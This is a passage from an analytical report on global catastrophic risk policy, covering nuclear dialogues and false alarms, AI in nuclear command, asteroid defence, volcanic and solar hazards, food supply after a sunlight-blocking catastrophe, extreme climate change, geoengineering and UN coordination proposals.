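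The organisers of the Pugwash conferences invited scientists, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent people with access to the Soviet leadership. At the 1964 conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against defences that could shoot down missiles. They thought each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences, and that a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the enemy's remaining missiles. Many Soviet participants found it strange to object to defence, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made the same point to President Johnson in 1967. Over several years of meetings, some of the Soviet scientists changed their minds and took the argument to officials at home. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites.

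To credit Pugwash with this, a historian has to show that the meetings changed the scientists' views, that the scientists reached the leaders, and that the leaders would otherwise have decided differently. The last step is the weakest. Rani thinks it is about as likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits anyway as that the scientists' concerns were important in persuading them. That estimate is weak support for Rani's description of the case as a "big win". Soviet records could provide a better test. If arguments from Pugwash began to appear in memos to the leadership soon after a meeting, and nobody in Moscow had made them before, the evidence for Pugwash's influence would be much stronger.

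Pugwash is also famous because it seems to have worked, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary dialogue achieves. Rani replies that a few large successes may account for most of the value of such talks, so it is important to know how large a success can be. A funder would also need to know how rare large successes are.

Donors are paying for new dialogues on the same model. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* reports that its support allowed the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, to restart a US-China nuclear dialogue, which then held its first in-person meeting in five years. In 2025 the fund gave the institute $250,000 for a dialogue that also includes Russia. This shows that experts are talking, but not that the talks have affected policy. Organisers could make any effect easier to trace by recording participants' views before and after each meeting and noting which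 officials they briefed.

*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* recommends that funders ask how important the subject is, whether the organisers can attract the right people, and how ideas will reach policymakers. Dialogues can do harm if participants pass on false claims or dangerous technical knowledge. Ruhl, who has led Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks, suggests that organisers put some topics off limits and demand evidence for claims about military capabilities.

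### False alarms, launch authority and AI

Warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet strike because a training simulation was running on the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. In 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had sent advance notice, but it never reached the crews, so an agreement on launch notices also depends on each government passing them to its radar crews.

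These errors are dangerous because some weapons are ready to fire within minutes. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that countries keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. After officers detect and assess an attack, an American president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Only the president can give the order, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

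Some reformers would require a second official to agree before a president could launch nuclear weapons. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have repeatedly proposed a law that would stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and authorised their use. This would restrain a reckless president, but the president could still launch in response to a false alarm of an attack.

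Taking missiles off high alert would address false alarms more directly. Crews could store warheads separately, for example, so that a launch took hours or days. Opponents worry that in a crisis both sides would race to re-arm, and that the slower one would be vulnerable. Submarines at sea weaken this objection, since they are hard to find and could retaliate even if a first strike destroyed every missile on land. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may have started to deploy a few together. It is also developing an early-warning system, which could expose a third large power to false alarms.

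Many nuclear command systems already use AI. Kristensen and Korda report that analysts assume it is mainly used for supporting tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, rather than for targeting or launch decisions. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on AI in nuclear command systems.

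Human control over a nuclear launch can be weaker than it sounds. A president with ten minutes to decide may accept what the software recommends, and an officer who trusts the system may not question it as Petrov did. But AI could also help officers recognise a false alarm by comparing data from many sensors. A useful rule would therefore have to cover the use of AI in warning and advice as well as in the launch order.

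Wilfred Wan, in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, thinks diplomats have focused too narrowly on AI in command systems. He is more concerned about ordinary military operations that affect nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Wan argues that the consequences could have been far worse if Russia had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. He wants nuclear states to tell each other which actions they would regard as escalation, including actions in space and cyberspace.

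### Limiting the damage

A war that begins with a few nuclear weapons could be stopped before thousands are used. To stop it, leaders would have to communicate, believe each other's offers and make their own forces obey a ceasefire, possibly after losing much of their command system. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* argues that funders have neglected this problem. The fund gave $400,000 to a research project on ending a nuclear war, led by Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, and Kori Schake, a defence expert. Governments can also prepare shelters, and food stocks could save many people from the famine that might follow.

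Critics fear that such plans make nuclear war more thinkable, because a leader who expects to keep a war limited may be readier to risk one. Whether the plans are worthwhile depends on the size of this effect. If they reduce the deaths in a war by a fraction d, they save lives overall unless they raise the chance of war by more than:

d / (1 − d)

A plan that would cut deaths in a nuclear war by 10% is worthwhile unless it makes war over 11% more likely. Research on ceasefires seems very unlikely to affect a leader's decision that much. The objection that preparing for war makes it more likely is much stronger against missile defences, which could make a leader feel safe enough to strike and give rivals a reason to build more missiles, as Ruina and Gell-Mann argued. The United States is now planning a missile defence system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

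### Deterrence as protection and as danger

Supporters of nuclear deterrence see it as the main protection against another world war. The major powers have not fought one another directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and fear of retaliation is a plausible reason. Russia invaded Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, but has avoided open war with NATO. On this view, deep cuts to nuclear arsenals could be dangerous if they tempted an enemy to attack.

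Critics see the same weapons as the main danger, because deterrence has to work every time. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, challenges the logic of deterrence. Korda warns in the same SIPRI release that authoritarian leaders may receive inaccurate information in a crisis and may not act rationally.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are not enough to establish how likely one is. If the chance had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of avoiding one until now.

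The disagreement also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be. Suppose, for illustration, that without nuclear weapons a world war would kill 70 million people every 50 years, and that deterrence prevents all such wars. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people, deterrence would save lives on average only if nuclear wars happened less than once in about 3,600 years. If it killed 800 million, the threshold would be once in about 570 years. The superforecasters' estimate of a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 implies roughly one every 1,900 years, which is between those two thresholds.

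Supporters and critics of nuclear deterrence can support many of the same measures. A government that relies on deterrence has good reason to want reliable warning systems and a working hotline, because an accidental war would defeat the purpose of deterrence. The two sides disagree mainly about how many weapons deterrence needs and how quickly leaders must be able to use them.

### Private money and the October 2026 grants

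The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers to pool money for larger projects. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and funded 12 projects for a total of $5.44 million, according to Founders Pledge. The number of applications suggests that many researchers are short of funding, though it doesn't show how many of the rejected projects deserved it.

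Founders Pledge's own fund recorded three nuclear grants in October 2026, worth $250,000 in all. Founders Pledge describes their purposes as follows:

- $100,000 to continue the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, including exercises meant to produce recommendations for UN talks
- $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear use, through US-China discussions with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and a US-Russia exercise about a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon
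- $70,000 to assess whether an independent centre could pool satellite-tracking data from middle powers and companies

The last two deal with the escalation that worries Wan. If a satellite that warns of missile launches suddenly failed, its owner might suspect an attack meant to blind it before a nuclear strike. Neutral tracking data might show that debris had hit the satellite, but it would be less help in identifying a cyberattack or an internal fault. The centre would also have to deliver its findings within minutes or hours, and a government would have to trust them over its own intelligence. The grant pays only for a feasibility study, which could establish whether any nuclear-armed state would use the data.

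## Natural hazards, extreme climate change and the food supply

Asteroid impacts are the clearest case of a catastrophic risk that governments have reduced. Nobody can stop a large volcanic eruption or a solar storm, so policy on those hazards is mostly monitoring and preparation. Many food plans would help after an eruption, an impact or a nuclear war, since all three could block sunlight.

### Searching for asteroids

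Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to Earth's. In the 1990s Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 1 km across within ten years. NASA met the target, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). The Global Challenges Foundation reports that astronomers have found 878 objects this size, more than 96% of the estimated total.

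The search for large asteroids lowered the estimated risk of an impact because astronomers could calculate the orbits of those they found, and none of them is expected to hit Earth in the next century. If the undiscovered ones are no more dangerous than average, the remaining risk is about 4% of the estimate before the search. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception because they can arrive with little warning.

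In 2005, Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region and kill millions. NASA missed the target and had found about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). If there are about 25,000 such objects, as NASA's planetary defence officer told a conference in February 2026, some 14,000 have yet to be found.

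The total number of discoveries is a poor guide to this gap. *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026) reports that astronomers catalogued their 40,000th near-Earth asteroid in September. Despite the headline, most are not a threat. Only about 2,400 of the 38,000 known in 2025 counted as potentially hazardous.

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find the rest. Many asteroids are too dark to see easily in visible light, but they absorb sunlight and give off heat, which an infrared telescope can detect. Being in space will also let it search closer to the direction of the Sun, which is difficult for telescopes on the ground. In 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres wide on the day it passed between Earth and the Moon.

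The NEO Surveyor telescope should find two-thirds of the hazardous asteroids over 140 metres in its first five years, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. The telescope's lead scientist told Congress that it could reach 90% in 10 to 12 years. NASA has said that reaching 90% without it would take at least 30 years. Funding shortages pushed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The project has since made up some time, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027.

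In May 2025 only one full-time civil servant and one contractor ran NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which oversees the search for near-Earth objects. The inspector general also found overdue repairs at observatories, just as NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile are about to make many more discoveries that other telescopes must follow up.

### Deflecting one

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the impact shortened this by 33 minutes. It changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second.

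So small a change can be enough if it comes early. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, a push along its path changes its later position by roughly:

shift ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

The factor of three arises because the push also changes how long each orbit takes, so the asteroid gets further ahead or behind every time round. A change of 2.7 millimetres a second would shift it by about 2,600 km in ten years. Shifting it by Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, would take 25 years. An asteroid twice as wide has about eight times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by an eighth as much. Deflection depends heavily on finding asteroids early, because a collision discovered two years ahead might need a far larger push than any spacecraft could give.

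In November 2026, the European Space Agency's Hera mission reached Dimorphos, an asteroid that an earlier spacecraft had deliberately hit. One face is now flattened into a crater as wide as the asteroid, which is tumbling, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Hundreds of boulders also orbit Dimorphos and its companion asteroid. Rock thrown off by the impact pushed Dimorphos like the recoil of a gun, which made the deflection much larger than the momentum of the impacting spacecraft alone would explain. Hera will measure the mass of Dimorphos so that scientists can work out how large this extra push was (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026). A solid asteroid might throw off much less rock, so one test can't show how well the method would work on another target.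 No second spacecraft is ready, but the Washington Times (2026) report that humanity currently has no way to deflect an asteroid is too strong as a statement about the technology.

### The test of 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 1.3%, above the 1% threshold for an international warning. The UN space office then notified every member state, for the first time under the warning rules. Twenty space agencies also met to consider planning a deflection, as they must when an object over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years, and decided it was too early.

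The estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth rose to 3.1% and then fell to 0.004% by 24 February. This pattern is normal because early observations leave a wide range of possible paths. As astronomers narrow the range, Earth takes up a larger share of it until they can rule out a collision. The asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until James Webb Space Telescope observations ruled that out in February 2026. It will miss by about 22,900 km, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

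The asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres wide, so it could have destroyed a city but not caused a global catastrophe. The episode showed that the warning system works, at least when astronomers have years before a possible impact. It didn't test whether governments would agree on who should launch a deflection mission, or on who would be responsible if a failed mission moved the point of impact from one country to another.

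### Volcanoes

Large eruptions are much more likely than asteroid impacts with similar effects, but governments spend far less on preparing for them. *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022) puts the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at one in six. The last one, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people nearby. It also cooled the northern hemisphere enough for crops to fail in Europe and North America the following summer.

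Cassidy and Mani point out that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to asteroid defence, while no comparable programme deals with the global effects of volcanic eruptions. Since 1950, only about 27% of eruptions have had even one instrument, such as a seismometer, nearby. Cassidy and Mani want better records of past eruptions, more instruments on the ground and a satellite dedicated to volcanoes. They also want research into whether people could counteract the cooling after an eruption.

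Monitoring has a good record of saving people close to a volcano. Before Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, scientists noticed the warning signs and officials evacuated the area, which the US Geological Survey estimates saved at least 5,000 lives. But evacuation doesn't help farmers on other continents, who can be affected by the cooling a year later. A forecast of which regions will be too cold or dry would help them choose different crops before planting.

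Smaller eruptions could also cause global harm if they happened near busy shipping lanes, undersea cables or important factories. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) identifies seven places where active volcanoes are close to such infrastructure, including Taiwan and the Strait of Malacca. Companies and governments can reduce this danger by using alternative routes and suppliers, which would also help in a war or an earthquake.

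### Solar storms and power grids

The Sun sometimes throws out a large cloud of charged gas. If the cloud reaches Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through the ground and into long power lines. These currents are nearly direct, but grid transformers are built for alternating current, so they can overheat and the grid's voltage can become unstable. In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm of this kind cut off power to six million people in Quebec for about nine hours.

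The benchmark for a severe solar storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs around the world. Riley (2012) estimated a 12% chance of another in any decade, while Moriña and colleagues (2019) put it between about 0.5% and 2%. Estimates of the damage also vary. A 2013 study for the insurance market Lloyd's suggested that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for between 16 days and two years. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid concluded in 2012 that a voltage collapse was more likely than widespread damage to transformers. Operators might recover from a voltage collapse within days, but replacing a large transformer can take years.

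This dispute affects what governments should pay for. If voltage collapse is the main danger, operators mostly need warning and rehearsed procedures, such as postponing maintenance and starting up reserve power stations. Satellites 1.5 million km from Earth can measure an approaching cloud and give operators roughly 15 minutes to an hour of warning. If a storm would burn out many transformers, utilities also need spares and devices that block the currents. A blocking device can divert current to other transformers, so utilities have to plan for the whole network.

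American utilities must test their networks against a model of a solar storm expected about once a century, and fix the weaknesses they find. A Carrington-sized storm could be more severe than the one modelled. Long power cuts would also soon disrupt the food supply, since pumps, refrigerators and fertiliser factories need electricity.

### How a darkened sky becomes a famine

Researchers call a sudden loss of sunlight an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. It would lead to famine in four steps:

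1. A nuclear war sets cities on fire, and the fires send black soot high into the air. A volcano releases sulphur dioxide instead, which turns into droplets of sulphate.
2. The particles reach the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash them out. Sunlight heats soot and makes it rise further, so it can stay up for years. Sulphate usually lasts a year or two.
3. Soot absorbs sunlight and sulphate reflects it, so less reaches the ground. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and frost shortens the growing season.
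4. Harvests fail in many countries at once. Exporters keep their food at home, and importers run through their stocks.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled all four steps for nuclear war in *Global food insecurity and famine*. The table gives three of their scenarios.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
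| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Global calorie production falls by about 7% over five years in the smallest war and by about 90% within three or four years in the largest.

Most of the scientific criticism concerns the soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long, too little to change the climate much. Robock and others replied that the simulation used a suburb of Atlanta with too little to burn and stopped the fire too soon. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the Livermore laboratory, found that the result depends heavily on the amount of fuel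 in the burning area. Dense Asian cities may hold far more fuel than an American suburb, but nobody has measured it well enough to resolve the disagreement.

The largest scenario also assumes more weapons than the two countries now deploy, and many of those would be aimed at missile silos and bases rather than cities.

The famine figures come from a model in which international trade stops and people do little to replace the lost food. Both assumptions may be too pessimistic. But the famine could also be worse than estimated, because the model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops if soot damaged the ozone layer. The UN General Assembly has set up a panel of 21 scientists to review the effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating the panel.

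### How long stored food would last

The world holds roughly 900 million tonnes of cereals at the end of a season. A kilogram of grain provides about 3,500 calories, so a survival ration of 2,100 calories a day requires 0.6 kg. For 8 billion people that comes to 4.8 million tonnes a day:

900 million ÷ 4.8 million ≈ 188 days, or about six months

If reduced harvests still supplied 60% of the ration, the same stocks would last about 15 months. The calculation assumes that the food is shared equally, which it wouldn't be. China holds about half of the world's cereal stocks. If it kept them, its people would have food for nearly 18 months and everyone else would have less than four.

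The time of year also matters, because food stocks are much lower just before the northern harvest than just after it. A war in June could therefore be much deadlier than the same war in October.

### Producing food without much sun

The quickest response is to stop feeding grain to animals. Livestock eat about a billion tonnes of cereals in a normal year, enough to give everyone the same ration for another seven months. Farmers would have to slaughter most pigs and poultry early, but cattle and sheep could still eat grass. Governments could also stop crops from being turned into fuel. These measures need little new technology but work only while there is grain to divert.

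Farmers could also try growing hardy crops such as potatoes, wheat and barley in tropical areas that had become too cold for rice or maize, provided that someone had stored the right seed and could ship it in time. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, calculated that world maize production would fall by about 80% in the worst nuclear winter. Switching to maize varieties that mature faster would raise production by only about 10% compared with doing nothing, which is too little to make up for the loss.

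Much of the research on other foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017. Its researchers have studied seaweed, which grows quickly on ropes in cool, dim water. *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war* (Jehn et al., 2024) estimates that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of this because of seaweed's high iodine content, and the rest would go to animal feed and biofuel.

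Factories can also grow edible bacteria on natural gas or hydrogen to make single-cell protein. Companies already sell it as animal feed, so the basic process works. García Martínez and colleagues (2022) estimated that a crash building programme using natural gas could meet around a tenth of the world's protein needs after one year. The programme would need steel, skilled workers and working gas supplies, which a nuclear war might destroy. The proposal is more convincing for a volcanic winter, which would leave most factories standing.

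No single food would be enough, because new sources take time to scale up. Stored grain lasts about six months if everyone gets an equal ration, while seaweed takes at least nine months to reach full scale and protein factories take longer. Animal feed and the remaining harvests have to cover the gap. Rivers and colleagues (2024), also at ALLFED, combined these measures in a model and concluded that the world could feed everyone even in the worst nuclear winter, if countries adapted quickly and kept trading. The model shows only that producing enough food is physically possible, and frightened governments might not cooperate.

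Many countries restricted food exports to protect their own people when grain prices rose in 2007 and 2008, a much milder crisis than a global catastrophe would be. Martin and Anderson (2012) estimated that such policies caused about 45% of the rise in the price of rice. In 2022 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food bought by the World Food Programme for humanitarian aid. Governments could extend that promise to catastrophes, although it would be hardest to keep during the worst shortages.

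Estimates of the cost per life saved are very low but very uncertain. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) calculated that planning and research on alternative foods would cost at most $400 per life saved. They assumed that a catastrophe cutting the world's food supply by 10% has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill about 500 million people, which implies an average of 5 million deaths a year. This seems high, since no famine in the past century came close to killing 500 million people. Even if the average were a hundred times lower, their upper limit would be $40,000 per life, still far below what rich countries spend to prevent a death.

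No government appears to have published a full plan for feeding its people through a nuclear or volcanic winter. Several countries have reserves that would help. Switzerland requires companies to store several months' supply of staple foods, Finland keeps at least six months of grain, and Norway began rebuilding its grain reserve in 2024. Each country needs its own plan. New Zealand, for example, produces far more food than its people eat, even in models of a severe nuclear winter, so its plan would mainly need to address replacing imported fuel.

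### The worst cases of climate change

Ordinary climate policy is meant to limit warming by cutting emissions, which also makes the worst outcomes less likely. Policy on extreme climate risk deals with unlikely but disastrous outcomes, such as warming of more than 4°C. It adds research on those outcomes, warning systems for abrupt changes, plans for coping with them and rules for cooling the planet in an emergency.

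Abrupt changes can begin when a system such as an ice sheet passes a tipping point, after which it may keep changing even if the temperature stops rising. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that warm-water coral reefs have already passed theirs. One of the most worrying changes for food would be the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. The OECD estimated in *Managing Climate Risks, Facing up to Losses and Damages* (2021) that a collapse combined with 2.5°C of warming would more than halve the land suitable for growing wheat and maize.

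Scientists look for early warning of a tipping point in how a system recovers from small disturbances. As the system nears the tipping point, it usually recovers more slowly, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) applied this idea to sea temperatures and estimated that the Atlantic circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) then showed that reasonable changes to the data and assumptions gave dates from 2050 to beyond the year 8000, so although the signal may be real, scientists cannot yet use it to predict when a collapse would happen.

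The foundation complains that a 1% chance of an asteroid impact triggers an international response, while no comparable arrangement exists for the Atlantic circulation. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because three centres can independently calculate an asteroid's orbit and get nearly the same answer, whereas climate scientists have no method that gives such close agreement about a tipping point. Governments could instead agree to act on measurements, for example if the circulation weakens by a set amount over several years. That would require reliable long-term funding for the instruments, which have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004.

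Some governments have started preparing for climate tipping points. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £81 million on a warning system focused on Greenland's ice and the North Atlantic. In 2025 Iceland declared a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation a national security risk, which brings more departments into the planning.

### Rules for cooling the planet

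Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying sulphate into the stratosphere, a method called solar geoengineering that imitates a volcanic eruption. Pinatubo's eruption cooled the world by about 0.5°C for about a year, so the spraying would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated that a programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years. Dozens of countries could afford that, so one government could change the global climate without other countries' consent.

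Solar geoengineering might be the only way to lower temperatures within a few years. Supporters of research argue that a government facing a disaster may try it, and should know the effects first. Opponents want an international agreement never to use it. They fear that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions and could shift the rains that farmers elsewhere depend on.

Cooling the planet with stratospheric sulphate could also compound another catastrophe. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights that deliver the sulphate, it would fall out within a year or two, and the warming it had offset would return within a decade or so. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) called this a "double catastrophe", because survivors would face rapid warming when they were least able to adapt. The danger grows with the amount of cooling, so a rule limiting the cooling to a few tenths of a degree would make a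 sudden stop much less harmful. Backup aircraft in several countries would also help, unless a disaster disabled them all.

Few rules govern geoengineering so far. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but the decision isn't binding and the United States is not a party. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments couldn't agree even to set up a study group. Mexico has said it will ban experiments, and Tennessee and Florida have passed bans. ARIA is spending about £57 million on cooling research that may include small outdoor tests, and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles. A basic international rule could require anyone planning an outdoor test to announce it in advance and publish the results. Countries could accept this rule even if they disagree about whether to use the technology.

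## International bodies and proposals for global coordination

A country can store food or protect its power grid alone, but it can't stop another country from starting a nuclear war or letting a pathogen escape. To reduce those dangers, it has to work through treaties and international bodies. Most of these deal with a single hazard, and several catastrophic risks, including geoengineering, have no international organisation responsible for them.

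### A map of the existing rules

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) examines how well these arrangements cover the main risks. Rhodes and Kemp did the research at CSER for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019, and the 2024 version is a reprint. It assesses eight hazards, mostly taken from one of the foundation's reports, and two underlying drivers of risk, inequality and ecological collapse.

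For most of these, they mapped the "regime complex", meaning all the institutions that deal with the same international problem. They included expert networks and campaign groups as well as treaties and UN agencies, because scientists do most of the work on some hazards. They then described what the institutions covered and left out. The first two columns of findings below are theirs, and the last adds later events.

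| Hazard | Covered in 2019 | Main gap in 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Prevention, through many treaties | Preparing for the effects | New START expired in 2026 |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad, across human, animal and plant health | No checks on biological weapons; weak national capacity | Pandemic Agreement adopted in 2025 but not in force |
| Climate change | Science, emissions and adaptation | Extreme warming and tipping points | The United States left the Paris Agreement again in 2026 |
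| Asteroids | Detection and warning | Preparing for an impact | First formal UN warning in 2025 |
| AI | Expert and campaign groups only | No direct law on human-level AI | UN scientific panel created in 2025 |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions | Binding rules on almost everything | Governments failed to agree on a study group in 2024 |
| Supervolcanoes | Data-sharing between scientists | No organisation in charge | No new intergovernmental body |
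| Unknown risks | Scattered attempts at foresight | No established arrangements | First UN Global Risk Report in 2025 |

The number of treaties is a poor guide to safety. The arrangements for asteroids work better than those for nuclear weapons, even though hardly any treaties cover asteroids and many cover nuclear weapons. Resources also matter. Rhodes and Kemp report that the body enforcing the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff and €70 million a year, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people.

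Rhodes and Kemp also warn that it is unclear how to compare the gaps for different risks. Their summary lists asteroids among the hazards with more gaps than effective policy, although their chapter praises the work on detection. The study is therefore more useful for identifying who is responsible for what than for ranking the risks.

As of 2026, no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) comes closest, but it concentrates on natural disasters below the global scale. The UN Security Council can act on wars, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision.

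One proposal is for "tail risk treaties", in which governments would agree in advance to step up action quickly if a particular warning sign appeared. The asteroid warning rules already work a little like this, but most other hazards have no measurement that scientists trust and nobody to confirm that it has reached the trigger.

### The UN disaster office looks at larger disasters

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), which UNDRR published with the International Science Council, CSER and other partners, examines which hazards could grow into global catastrophes. It starts from UNDRR's official list of 302 hazards and draws on a research review, expert consultation and 254 responses to a survey that asked which hazards could escalate to a global catastrophic or existential risk.

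The ten hazards on which respondents agreed most were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antibiotic and other drug resistance, and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radioactive materials, failures of infrastructure, and weaknesses in internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

Respondents also named AI and climate change, which the official list did not include as hazards.

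The survey is weak evidence that these are the right ten. Of the 77 people who answered about flash floods, 38 said such floods could escalate. A flash flood seems very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, so many respondents probably had a lower standard in mind. A hazard also needed only five answers to qualify. If experts were evenly divided about a hazard, all five respondents would say yes about 3% of the time, so a few of the 302 hazards could reach the top by luck.

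The report's advice to governments doesn't depend on the exact list. Stauffer and colleagues favour a form of all-hazards policy, because hazards share features such as rapid growth and effects that cross borders. They also think that central parts of government should take charge of catastrophic risks, because disaster agencies already have enough to do. They use past disasters to illustrate the usual failings, such as the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa. None of these disasters was a global catastrophe, as they acknowledge, so the cases may understate how badly existing institutions would cope with one.

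The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation, paid for the survey and the research review, and some of its staff co-wrote the report. The report therefore shows that UNDRR was willing to publish on the subject, but not that the subject was a priority for UNDRR.

### The Pact for the Future

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a UN summit in September 2024. In its opening paragraphs, they warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They also wrote that a nuclear war could pose an existential threat to humanity. Diplomats can cite this agreed wording when they raise the subject, but the pact isn't legally binding and these passages don't require governments to do anything.

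Some states objected even to this text. Russia tabled a last-minute amendment, complaining that the negotiations lacked transparency and that the text violated the sovereignty and equality of states. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reports that Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua supported the amendment. Congo opposed it on behalf of the African states, and 143 countries voted to set it aside.

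### What happened to the emergency platform

The most practical proposal for catastrophes in the early drafts was an "emergency platform", first suggested by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in 2021. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) explains how it would have worked. It was a set of procedures rather than a permanent organisation. The Secretary-General would judge how severe, widespread and complex a crisis was and whether existing bodies could cope. After consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, among others, the Secretary-General could bring together governments, international banks, companies and charities to make public commitments.

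The models for such a crisis were the 2008 financial crash, COVID-19 and the rise in food prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. All three fall far short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. A platform might still have been useful in a much larger disaster if governments could communicate and still had resources to share.

Member states and outside critics raised several objections, some of which contradicted each other:

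- Some developing countries feared that a platform could override their sovereignty.
- Others suspected that a crisis would qualify only once it hurt rich countries. Guterres didn't want numerical criteria, while some critics wanted them to keep politics out of the decision.
- Some called the platform redundant because the Secretary-General could already bring people together, as he did over food, energy and finance in 2022.
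- Some thought it would achieve little because it came with no new money.

The United States was more favourable, and welcomed the plan to develop protocols for emergency platforms, according to Global Policy Forum (2024).

The redundancy objection is fair for a crisis like the one in 2022. But the original proposal also included regular exercises and arrangements for extra staff, which nobody can improvise during a disaster.

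Negotiators weakened the proposal in stages:

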